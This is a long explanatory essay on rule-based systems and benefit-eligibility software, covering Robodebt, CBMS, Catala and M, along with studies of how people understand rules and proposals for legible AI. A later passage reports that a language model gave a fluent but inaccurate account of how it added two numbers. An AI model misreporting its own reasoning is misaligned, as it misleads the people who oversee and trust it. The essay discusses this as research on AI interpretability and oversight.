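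Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, goes on benefits and correctly reports no income for the other half. The year's income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the rule counts $1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

Australian law based the benefit on actual income in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. The calculation was easy to understand, and many people who received the demands explained what was wrong with it. Government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before the scheme began. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based only on averaging was invalid, and it later repaid hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 examined why officials and ministers had continued the scheme for so long. Clearer code would not have helped,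 because the people in charge already had the information they needed to stop it.

### Four causes of unseen error

These cases are easy to treat as one story about incomprehensible software, but they involve four different causes, which call for different remedies.

Arkansas's home-care clients and the people who received unexplained decisions from CBMS could not see the code. Publishing the rules and keeping a trace of each decision would have helped them, and would have helped just as much if the systems had been small.

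In other cases, people may have been able to see the code but not understand it. The evidence is weakest for this explanation. Colorado's staff maintained the decision tables and still left hundreds of wrong rules in them, and no caseworker could have learned nearly 6,000 pages of workarounds. But nobody checked whether staff understood the tables, so poor training, haste and a lack of testing could also explain the errors.

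Rules also interacted. GAO's audit briefly describes the clearest example. In early 2020, some states quickly changed their systems so that nobody would lose Medicaid during the pandemic, including by adding manual overrides that blocked disenrollment. When normal renewals resumed in 2023, some of these overrides stopped the systems from attempting automatic renewals for some people, which made them more likely to lose coverage. The overrides were sensible when they were added, but they later affected a part of the process that the people who added them weren't thinking about.

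Finally, a single rule could be plainly wrong, as were Robodebt's averaging, the household test and all six of the Colorado rules in the table. A reader who knew the law could have understood each one and rejected it without studying any other rule.

Only some of this evidence supports the claim that rule bases become harder to understand as they grow. The pandemic overrides and Gavigan's competing categories support it directly, because people had to consider several rules together to see the problem. Colorado supports a weaker version, that mistakes can accumulate in a large system because nobody has time to compare every rule with the law. The time needed for that review grows in proportion to the number of rules, whereas the number of possible interactions grows much faster. Robodebt and the household test don't support the claim, and most of the individual cases in Tennessee are evidence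 about data rather than rules.

Errors caused by interactions between rules may be more common than the records show. Colorado's release notes list corrections one at a time, and a lawyer can more easily prove that one rule contradicts a regulation than that several lawful rules together produce a wrong result. The computer error that made Skai Anders lose her coverage could have been an interaction or a one-line mistake.

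### New Medicaid conditions due in 2027

A federal law from July 2025 gives states many new rules to program. By January 2027, most states that extended Medicaid to more low-income adults must require many of those aged 19 to 64 to work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. Parents of younger children, people who are medically frail and some others are exempt. States must also renew these adults' coverage every six months instead of every year. In 2026 they had to prepare new rules, links to data about work and health, and new letters, mostly in their existing systems.

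A simplified version of the central rule shows where earlier faults could recur:

- If an adult has fewer than 80 qualifying hours and there is no exemption on record, then begin to end coverage.

The second condition checks that a person has no exemption, but it can't distinguish someone without an exemption from someone whose medical records failed to load. Tennessee overlooked people like Hill for this reason, and MYCIN's default rules had a similar weakness. States must also consider every other basis for Medicaid before they decide that someone is ineligible, so the new rule has to work correctly with all the existing categories. With twice as many renewals, any mistake also has twice as many chances to take effect.

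Some of the older problems remained when this work began. By April 2024, CMS had found violations of the renewal rules in almost every state. Some states that had tested households were still checking individuals by hand and planned to automate the checks later. CMS officials told GAO that changes to eligibility systems can have unintended consequences for enrollees. GAO recommended that CMS record what it had learned and change its oversight accordingly, and CMS agreed.

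Colorado has to add the new conditions to CBMS, 22 years after its launch. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medicaid Correspondence* (2023) found at least one problem in 72 of the 80 letters it reviewed from the system, including contradictory messages and unclear instructions. Deloitte, which reviewed the system in 2005, is now its contractor. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, complains that Deloitte receives full payment for work that falls short if it can blame a "pre-existing condition" in the system, and that it produced many of the statistics the state used to judge its performance. The group wants a new contractor and a new system but expects the planning alone to take years. Meanwhile, the state has hired its first head of product for CBMS, who may not have the authority to make the changes the group considers necessary.

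## Writing law as checkable code (2018 to now)

Colorado's wrong rules would have been easier to find if the state had published each decision table next to the regulation behind it. Supporters of "Rules as Code" want governments to do roughly this by publishing, alongside the text that people read, an official version of the rules that software can run. The approach suits rules that leave little to judgement, such as tax calculations and the conditions for a benefit.

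### From a three-week trial to OpenFisca

In late January 2018, New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab brought together staff from the tax department, the business ministry, the office that drafts legislation and a private software company. They had three weeks to try turning legislation into models of its concepts and decisions, then into an outline of a program, then into code. The lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) argued that governments still make rules with methods from before the digital era, so what officials implement can differ from what the policy intended. The team wanted policy staff, drafters and programmers to work on the rules together from the start.

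Later trials included one with the state accident insurer, which judged the approach valuable, and one on Wellington's planning rules. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, began work on a guide to Rules as Code in November 2019, according to the Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as Code*.

In France, the open-source project OpenFisca already encoded tax and benefit rules in Python, and the state's public benefits simulator used it. As of March 2025, no American agency published its eligibility code as open source, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report by researchers at Georgetown University.

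### A statute and its code side by side

French and American researchers worked with lawyers to design Catala, a programming language for this kind of law. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) illustrates the language with section 121 of the US tax code, which covers people who sell their main home. Paragraph (a) lets them leave the profit out of their taxable income. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the amount to $250,000, (b)(2) raises the limit to $500,000 for some couples, and (b)(3) denies the benefit to anyone who used it in the previous two years.

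Statutes often state the general rule first and the exceptions later. In many programming languages, the special cases have to come first. Catala lets the programmer keep the statute's order and put the code for each paragraph directly below its text. A lawyer and a programmer write the code together and have to settle questions that the text leaves implicit. For example, paragraph (a) requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for two years out of five. They had to establish that a year means 365 days here, and that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap.

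### A heating allowance with a conflict

An invented benefit shows how exceptions work. The code is in simplified Catala, without the declarations that a full program needs.

Article 1: *A household receives a heating allowance of €100 a month.*

```
definition allowance equals €100
```

Article 2: *A household with a child under three receives €150.*

```
exception definition allowance
  under condition youngest_child_age < 3
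  consequence equals €150
```

The program first checks the exceptions. If exactly one applies, the program uses it to set the allowance. If none applies, the program uses the general definition. A household with a baby therefore gets €150, and one without young children gets €100.

Parliament then adds Article 3: *A household living above 1,000 metres receives €130.*

```
exception definition allowance
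  under condition altitude > 1000
  consequence equals €130
```

| Household | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No young child, in a valley | None | €100 |
| Baby, in a valley | Article 2 | €150 |
| No young child, at 1,400 metres | Article 3 | €130 |
| Baby, at 1,400 metres | Articles 2 and 3 | Conflict error |

In the last case, the program stops and shows the location of both definitions. A typical production-rule interpreter would have used its conflict resolution strategy to order the two rules, and the household would have received one amount without anyone learning that the law also supported a different one. Merigoux and colleagues write that such an error indicates either a programmer's mistake or "a fatal flaw in the law".

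Suppose the ministry decides that the higher amount should apply. The programmer gives Article 3's definition a label and makes Article 2 an exception to it. Families with a baby then get €150 at any altitude, and other mountain households still get €130. The priority is now explicit in the code, unlike in XCON's rules for power supplies.

Catala reports the conflict only when someone runs a case that triggers it. Anyone who tested the new article only on valley families and childless mountain households would miss it. A solver could search for such conflicts in advance, but the 2021 version of Catala accepted programs containing them and gave no warning.

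### What the layout helps people understand

The clearest gain is on the first test, reading a rule, because a reader can compare each piece of code with the article it implements. Merigoux and colleagues tried this with 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a short introduction, the students read code for part of section 121 in which the researchers had changed one comparison from "at most" to "at least". The students answered a questionnaire, asked the researchers questions for 15 minutes, and then answered the questionnaire again.

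Many more answers were positive the second time. Seven students said they could certify that the code followed the law exactly, though five of them had missed the error in it. The researchers found the results encouraging after a two-hour session and point out that the students didn't know American tax law.

Catala also makes a trace easier to follow, since its interpreter can list each definition it used and the matching place in the statute. New cases are easier to predict in one respect, because the result doesn't depend on the order in which facts arrive or rules are written. The compiler works out the order of the calculations from their dependencies and rejects circular definitions. Confluence analysis tries to establish the same property of order independence for production rules. But because the code follows the statute, its exceptions are scattered in the same way. Someone who has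 read only the code for paragraph (a) won't know that (b)(3) can cancel it.

The fourth test is predicting the effect of a change. When Parliament amends an article, maintainers at least know where to start, and conflict errors may then reveal some of the side effects. Nobody has measured how well Catala users do on the third or fourth test.

### Errors in French benefits, and in the law itself

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the rules for French family benefits into Catala. The benefits depend on the number of children and on the household's income and location. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The Catala version has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

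Its results matched those of the state's simulator on the test cases. The researchers then read the simulator's source code, which was part of OpenFisca, and found a mistake. The law exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income limit, but the code applied the limit to them. OpenFisca's developers corrected the code.

The error was in an official simulator and might have misled families about what they could claim. It isn't evidence that anyone received the wrong payment, because the family-benefits fund has its own software. It is also unclear how much Catala helped find the error. The people who found it had just worked through every relevant article of the law, and they might also have noticed it if they had written the rules in another programming language.

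In a larger project on housing benefits, a team found errors in the law's text. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that the team turned 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code in one and a half to two person-months, including 50 hours in which a lawyer and a programmer worked side by side. An executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and lacked a table of figures. The government fixed both errors in July 2022.

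### The old language of French income tax

Writing rules in a special language doesn't make them readable by itself. France has calculated income tax since the 1990s with rules in M, a language that its tax directorate designed. The 2018 rules filled 92,000 lines. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, print this simplified example:

```
TAXBREAK = if (CHILDRENCOUNT + 0 > 2)
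  then max(MINTAXBREAK, TAXOWED * 20 / 100)
  else MINTAXBREAK endif;
```

The rule gives a larger tax break to households with three or more children. In M, a box that the taxpayer left blank is undefined, not zero, and the "+ 0" turns it into a number. Without it, the comparison and the whole result would be undefined for a household that left the box blank, so the household would get no value for the tax break instead of the minimum. A maintainer might delete the "+ 0" because it looks pointless.

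Merigoux and colleagues needed more than a year to work out such conventions. They typed test cases into the government's online simulator, and later read the compiler's source code in the tax directorate's offices, on condition that they took none of it away. Outsiders could not reproduce the calculation from the published M rules alone, partly because 35,000 lines of unpublished C code ran the rules several times with different inputs. The directorate had added this code in 1995 because it lacked the expertise to extend M.

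The researchers wrote a new compiler, Mlang, and a language called M++ to replace the unpublished code. Mlang gave the right answer on all the official test cases they could use. They also automatically generated new cases, which tested calculations that the official ones didn't reach. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) suggests that M++ lets people understand and debate French tax law in new ways. That seems optimistic, because the tax rules themselves are still written in M, so a reader still has to know what "+ 0" does.

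In 2020 the directorate approved a move to Mlang, which the researchers expected to process all French tax returns within a few years. Government use of Catala was more limited as of March 2026, when Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentioned two proofs of concept, one at the tax directorate and one at the family-benefits fund. Merigoux says the fund's existing code has 6.9 million lines, so the 1,500-line study is weak evidence about how Catala would work at that scale.

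### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester usually compares a program's answer with the correct one, but working out the correct tax for thousands of people would require experts and a great deal of time. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, avoid this by comparing similar taxpayers. American tax law gives people aged 65 or over a larger deduction. If two people differ only in age, the older one should therefore get at least as large a refund:

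x ≡ₐgₑ y ∧ age(x) ≥ age(y) ⇒ F(x) ≥ F(y)

Here x and y are taxpayers, ≡ₐgₑ means they are identical except for age, and F is the refund. A program that breaks this relation must compute the wrong refund for at least one of them, even if the tester doesn't know the right refund for either.

The researchers wrote 16 such relations with tax experts and tested four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. One relation concerns a credit for workers on low incomes. In 2020, married couples filing together couldn't receive it if their income was above $56,844. Two couples who each earn $60,000 and differ only in whether they claim the credit should therefore get the same refund. But OpenTaxSolver gave different refunds in all 18,258 pairs tested, because it didn't check the income limit.

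| Relation | 2018 and 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income credit: no effect above the income limit | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Low-income credit: no effect for spouses filing separately (2018–2020 law) | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Education credit: no effect for spouses filing separately | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| Medical expenses: no effect below 7.5% of income | 0% | 0.04% | 20% |

The table gives the share of pairs that failed. These aren't error rates for real taxpayers, because the test generator searched for failures. The program broke none of the relations in the first two years, seven in 2020 and six in 2021. A few of the failures were rare and seemed to come from rounding.

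The second row shows how a faulty rule can become correct without anyone editing it. The 2020 version wrongly allowed spouses filing separately to claim the credit. The law then changed to allow this, so the researchers updated the relation and the 2021 version passed.

Rerunning the relations after each yearly update helps predict the effect of a change, but only for properties that somebody wrote down. If a program gave everyone $100 too little, most of these relations would still hold. The people who write the relations also have to read the law correctly. A test that changed only whether a mother qualified for Medicaid, and checked that her daughter's renewal stayed the same, would have exposed the household fault of 2023. But Illinois officials thought the law allowed a household check, so they would have had no reason to write that test.

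### Policy into code with language models

Translating law into code by hand is slow, and several groups have tried language models for the task. Digital Government Hub describes experiments with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on Medicaid and on SNAP, the programme formerly called food stamps. In one experiment, the model filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, and the researchers checked each value against the states' manuals.

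Without the policy documents, the model got every income and asset limit wrong in all three states, but it got the work requirements right. When the researchers gave it relevant extracts from the documents, its only errors were in the period before recertification in Georgia, deductions in Pennsylvania and the monthly payment in Texas. The document collection lacked the text needed for the Georgia answer, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving it blank.

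Writing a whole program was harder. The researchers asked for code to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work, and tried three ways of asking:

| Instructions | Did the program run? | Were its answers correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text and a short request | Yes, but unstably | No |
| Policy text and detailed instructions | Yes | Partly |
| Summary first, then an outline, then code | No | No |

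The third method failed because each step lost some of the policy. For example, the outline exempted everyone who cared for another person, but the policy exempts only those caring for a young child or someone incapacitated. Meaning changes in a similar way in ordinary benefit systems, as a statute is turned into a manual and then into software. The comparison used one small task, and the researchers graded the code by category, so it doesn't give an error rate.

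In another experiment, the model also left things out when answering questions about state policy documents. Its answers on Georgia's SNAP rules averaged 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy but only 1.7 for completeness. A reviewer who checks each statement would catch the inaccuracies but could easily overlook an exception the model left out.

Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so they would probably fail less often than these results suggest. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 was already relatively strong at turning tax cases and some of the statutory rules into logic without worked examples. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) recommends that lawyers inspect such code and that teams test it. Faster translation makes that review more important, because people could soon have far more code to compare with the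 law.

### Objections from legal scholars

According to Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future*, legal scholars in New Zealand concluded that if Parliament enacted code as law, it would undermine the courts' role and the separation of powers, and give the executive too much power. Courts decide what a statute means when its wording is open to interpretation, but a programmer has to choose one reading before the code can run. If that code were the law, the officials who wrote it would have made the courts' decision in advance.

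This could easily happen with the heating allowance. Articles 2 and 3 don't specify which amount a mountain family with a baby should receive. A programmer could remove the conflict error in a minute by choosing €130, and that choice would apply to every such family without Parliament or a court having considered it. Other questions, such as whether a child who spends alternate weeks with each parent belongs to the household, wouldn't cause an error, because the program would follow whatever definition the programmer had chosen.

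Catala's designers accept part of this objection. They limit the language to areas where the law is meant to work like a calculation, and they expect lawyers to review every interpretation. The New Zealand scholars support using code to represent the law, as long as the code isn't itself the legislation. A court could then overrule the code, and a citizen could argue that it misstates an article.

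That protection depends on people being willing to question the code. Citron found that caseworkers in Colorado tended to trust their system's answers, and official code printed beside the statute might seem even more authoritative. The side-by-side layout makes a misreading easier to find, but readers may assume that someone has already checked for one.

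## Tests of how well people understand rules, and the debate over legible AI (2016 to now)

Most of the law students who thought they could certify a piece of Catala code had missed the error in it. Machine learning researchers had reason to worry about the same kind of mistake, because many of them called decision trees and if-then rule lists "interpretable" and neural networks "black boxes", usually without testing either on people.

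### Grasping the whole and grasping the parts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word "interpretable" covered several ideas. One is simulatability, which requires that a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which requires only that each part of the model, such as one rule, makes sense by itself.

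A person may understand each rule in a large rule base but be unable to simulate the whole system by working through it by hand. Lipton concluded that rule-based systems and decision trees are not "intrinsically interpretable", and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, contrasts a system with too many rules to simulate, however simple each rule is, with a single perceptron, the smallest kind of neural network, which a person can simulate. A perceptron with three inputs takes three multiplications, an addition and a comparison.

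Lipton also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed for one case. In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next question. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million end points, yet a person can settle any one case by answering 20 questions. That person could work through cases all day and still see very little of the tree.

Lipton's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, but it has influenced practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, uses Lipton's categories and limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can follow them.

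### How people cope with a few rules

Layout affects how well people understand rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who had never used any of the three formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables in which exactly one row applied to each case. ONCOCIN's developers had formed the same impression of tables in 1982.

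In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions, most of them about using trees with 3 to 11 end points. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to go to find the answer. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the length of one path through it.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much harder longer rule sets are to use. They invented aliens with odd tastes in food and odd responses to medicine, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. A typical line specified which foods an alien wanted if it was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy. In the experiment on length, participants used sets of 2, 5 or 10 such lines.

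Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, though the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two topics tested (food and medicine). A second experiment introduced new concepts, each defined by a combination of conditions. Each extra concept added about six seconds, a significant effect in both topics. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules repeated its conditions in full.

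In these experiments, a named concept is the closest equivalent to one rule supplying a fact that another rule needs. The comparison with ordinary lines isn't quite fair, because people had to work through every concept but could skip most lines. Each name also appeared only twice in the rules, so naming a concept saved little reading. Still, the result gives some support to Compton's group, who had concluded that shared concepts in ripple-down rules caused more trouble than they were worth.

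Longer rule sets did not make people significantly less accurate. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably made them slower instead. The analysis also included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

### Questions about what would change

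People did worse when they had to work out the effect of a change. In the experiment on length, Lage and colleagues also asked whether altering one observation would change whether a recommendation suited the alien. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer these questions than to make simple predictions, and their odds of answering correctly were about a fifth to a quarter as high.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found a similar difficulty. They trained small neural networks to sort wines and mushrooms into two types, then explained the networks to 340 participants. Some participants saw a decision tree with two or three levels, some saw weights (numbers for how strongly each property counted towards one type), and some saw a mixture of the two. Participants first made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in front of them and some from memory.

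| Task | Explanation | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the network's answer | Tree, in view | 75% | 79% |
| Predict the network's answer | Tree, from memory | 64% | 64% |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The trees agreed with the networks on 90% of the cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored about 90%. A tree of this size has at most eight end points, but people lost much of its benefit once they couldn't see it. People shown weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. A maintainer of a large rule base also normally works partly from memory, because the whole base doesn't fit on a screen.

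Participants then had to change one property of a wine or mushroom so that the network would give the other answer. For wine, they succeeded 27% of the time with trees and 44% with weights. For mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference. The wine result may make rules look worse than they are, because each tree only approximated its network. A change that gave a new answer in the tree could leave the network's answer the same. A hand-written rule base doesn't have this problem, because its rules are the program itself.

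All these questions varied the case but kept the rules fixed. A maintainer who edits a rule has to think about every case the edit might affect, which is the fourth test of understanding. Only the equivalence task given to the business students came close to testing that.

### Predicting a system and stating its rule

Someone can pass one test of understanding and fail another. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned to predict an AI's decisions about time series, which are sequences of measurements, and then described the rule it followed. Among people who had received fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Of those 23, only 12 described the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong rule and two saw no pattern.

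Other people could describe the rule but not reliably predict its decisions. In a group whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but 9 of them predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions. The difficulty of describing unfamiliar data in a few sentences may explain part of the gap between describing and predicting. Even so, a colleague who can restate a rule for an auditor may not be able to predict what the system will do.

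### Judging whether a specification is safe

Many safety proposals depend on a person reading a formal specification and deciding whether it rules out harm. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can do this with signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about time, such as reaching a place within ten steps or always staying clear of a danger. The 62 volunteers saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

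Each person judged 30 specifications and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose.

Presenting the formal specifications in English or as a tree didn't help significantly. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident, and volunteers overall were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

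Most of the volunteers were not specialists and had only brief training. A team of engineers with several weeks and good tools would surely do better. But the volunteers typically erred by approving a specification that permits harm, which is the mistake a safety review most needs to avoid.

### Ten lines and 25 million assertions

The material in these studies was tiny compared with the systems whose maintainers had trouble.

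| System or study | Largest example |
|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues, experiment on length | 10 lines |
| Rawshan and colleagues | A tree with at most 8 end points |
| Piltaver and colleagues | A tree with 11 end points |
| Siu and colleagues | A specification with 49 symbols |
| XCON in 1987 | 6,200 rules |
| Cyc in about 2020 | Over 25 million assertions |

At one second per line, a person would need an hour and 43 minutes to search XCON's rules for a single answer. That estimate is too low, because it assumes that the person can consider each rule separately. None of the tested rule sets changed a working memory or ran in repeated cycles, so the studies left out the interactions that caused most of XCON's difficulties.

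The volunteers, however, had minutes to learn an unfamiliar task, while XCON's maintainers trained for about a year, so the studies can't show how well a trained person would understand 6,200 rules. But they found that people make many mistakes with a handful of rules, even when those rules don't interact.

### Explicit knowledge as a route to safer AI

Several proposals for safer AI nevertheless rely on people being able to read what a system knows or how it reasons. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that language models produce plausible answers without reliable knowledge or reasoning behind them. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have. The first is to explain any answer by responding to repeated "why" questions until it reaches basic knowledge with a known source. They also wrote that everyone the AI affects should be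 able to inspect its current ethical principles.

Lenat and Marcus's model for this was Cyc. One example uses Cyc's kind of reasoning to infer that a parent watching a daughter's first step is probably smiling. The argument combines six everyday assumptions, among them that people love their children and that a first step is an important achievement. A reader can question any of them. Lenat and Marcus thought that any trustworthy general AI would combine this kind of reasoning with language models, with each checking the other. For instance, they thought people should be suspicious if a language model made a claim that no logical argument supported.

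They also acknowledged that logic can mislead when a chain is long and each step is only usually true. If each of 100 independent steps were right 99% of the time, all 100 would be right only about 37% of the time. A reviewer checking one step at a time could reasonably accept every step and still be wrong about the conclusion.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) builds on the same list of abilities but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex.

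Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023. Its founders wanted to build systems that solve problems in the kinds of steps a person would take and whose abilities people could limit in advance. Developers would keep the opaque parts as small as possible. These systems could contain language models, so their legibility would come from familiar, bounded steps rather than hand-written rules.

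A third approach asks people to understand less. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a family of methods they called "guaranteed safe AI". These have three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

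The AI itself can remain a black box. People would need to understand only the world model and the specification. In some versions, language models would help write both.

### Could anyone check the world model?

A world model that covers everything a powerful AI might affect could be as large as Cyc, in which case Lipton's argument would apply to it. Reviewers could read any one statement but couldn't tell whether the whole model left out something dangerous. A proof wouldn't reveal the omission, because proofs hold only within the model. The capture-the-flag results suggest that readers can wrongly approve even a short specification.

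Supporters of symbolic systems can reply that safety doesn't require anyone to simulate the whole model. A symbolic system can give an exact trace of each conclusion, and engineers can correct the statement responsible for a mistake. They can also prove properties that no person could check by hand. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports such checks on machine-learned rules, using a program that looked for redundant rules and for overlapping rules that gave different predictions. Finding all the redundant rules in a set often took a few seconds, and about a minute in some cases.

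This reply is strongest for narrow tasks, such as controlling part of an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and broadly agree about which outcomes are unsafe. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because somebody would have to define harm for every subject the assistant might deal with. Being able to correct one statement is also less reassuring when other conclusions depend on that statement. Ripple-down rules solved that problem by restricting how rules could affect each other, but a general world model couldn't work under the same restriction.

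### What researchers can do with neural networks

A computer can also trace a neural network exactly, by recording every number that led to an output. But the numbers have no obvious meaning, so networks lack the property Lipton called decomposability. Interpretability researchers try to assign meanings to the numbers afterwards.

Interpretability researchers have made progress. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of features, or recurring patterns of activity, inside one of its Claude models. Many matched recognisable ideas. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. In 2025 the company traced some of the steps between features. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those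 for California, it answered Sacramento.

These methods therefore offer partial versions of a trace and a targeted edit. But Anthropic's researchers reported that their tracing method, which relied on a simplified copy of the model, gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Editing a feature may also have side effects that nobody can list in advance. Proofs exist mainly for small networks or for narrow properties, such as whether a slight change to an image can alter the label the network gives it.

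In 2026, it is still much easier to follow a trace or prove a property in a symbolic system than in a language model. It is much less certain that people can better predict how a symbolic system will handle new cases, since XCON's maintainers struggled with that too. The comparison also favours rules because no hand-written rule base can do most of what a current language model does. A rule base with the same abilities, if anyone could write one, might be far larger than Cyc.

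A language model can also produce a fluent explanation of its own reasoning, but the explanation may be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. In fact, one set of features inside the model had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. MYCIN's explanations were much stiffer, but they showed the rules the program had used.

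### AI tools that explain code

Language models can also explain other programs, including rule bases that their maintainers no longer understand. A maintainer could ask a model why XCON had two power-supply rules in a certain order, and the model could read all 6,200 rules before answering. The maintainer may still not understand the program after reading the answer. Tests of AI-written Soar rules and benefit code mostly measured whether the rules worked, rather than whether people understood them.

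In a 2024 study of ordinary code, Daye Nam and colleagues gave 32 people an assistant that explained unfamiliar code inside their editor. The participants completed more of their programming tasks with the assistant than with a web search, but did not show significantly better understanding.

In the other, published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write two short programs with a library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

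People who asked the assistant about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had written, tended to score much better than those who simply delegated the work. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to use the assistant in these ways, so the scores may differ because more capable or more curious engineers chose to ask questions.

Both experiments were short, involved little code and used older models. A current model would probably explain a large codebase more accurately, but that wouldn't by itself make people study the explanation. Rule bases have the advantage that a maintainer can check a model's explanation. For example, to check that a rule never fires for a certain kind of order, the maintainer can run the rules on such orders or use a checker to look for a proof. After confirming this, the maintainer would still have to work through the rules to predict the next case without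 help.
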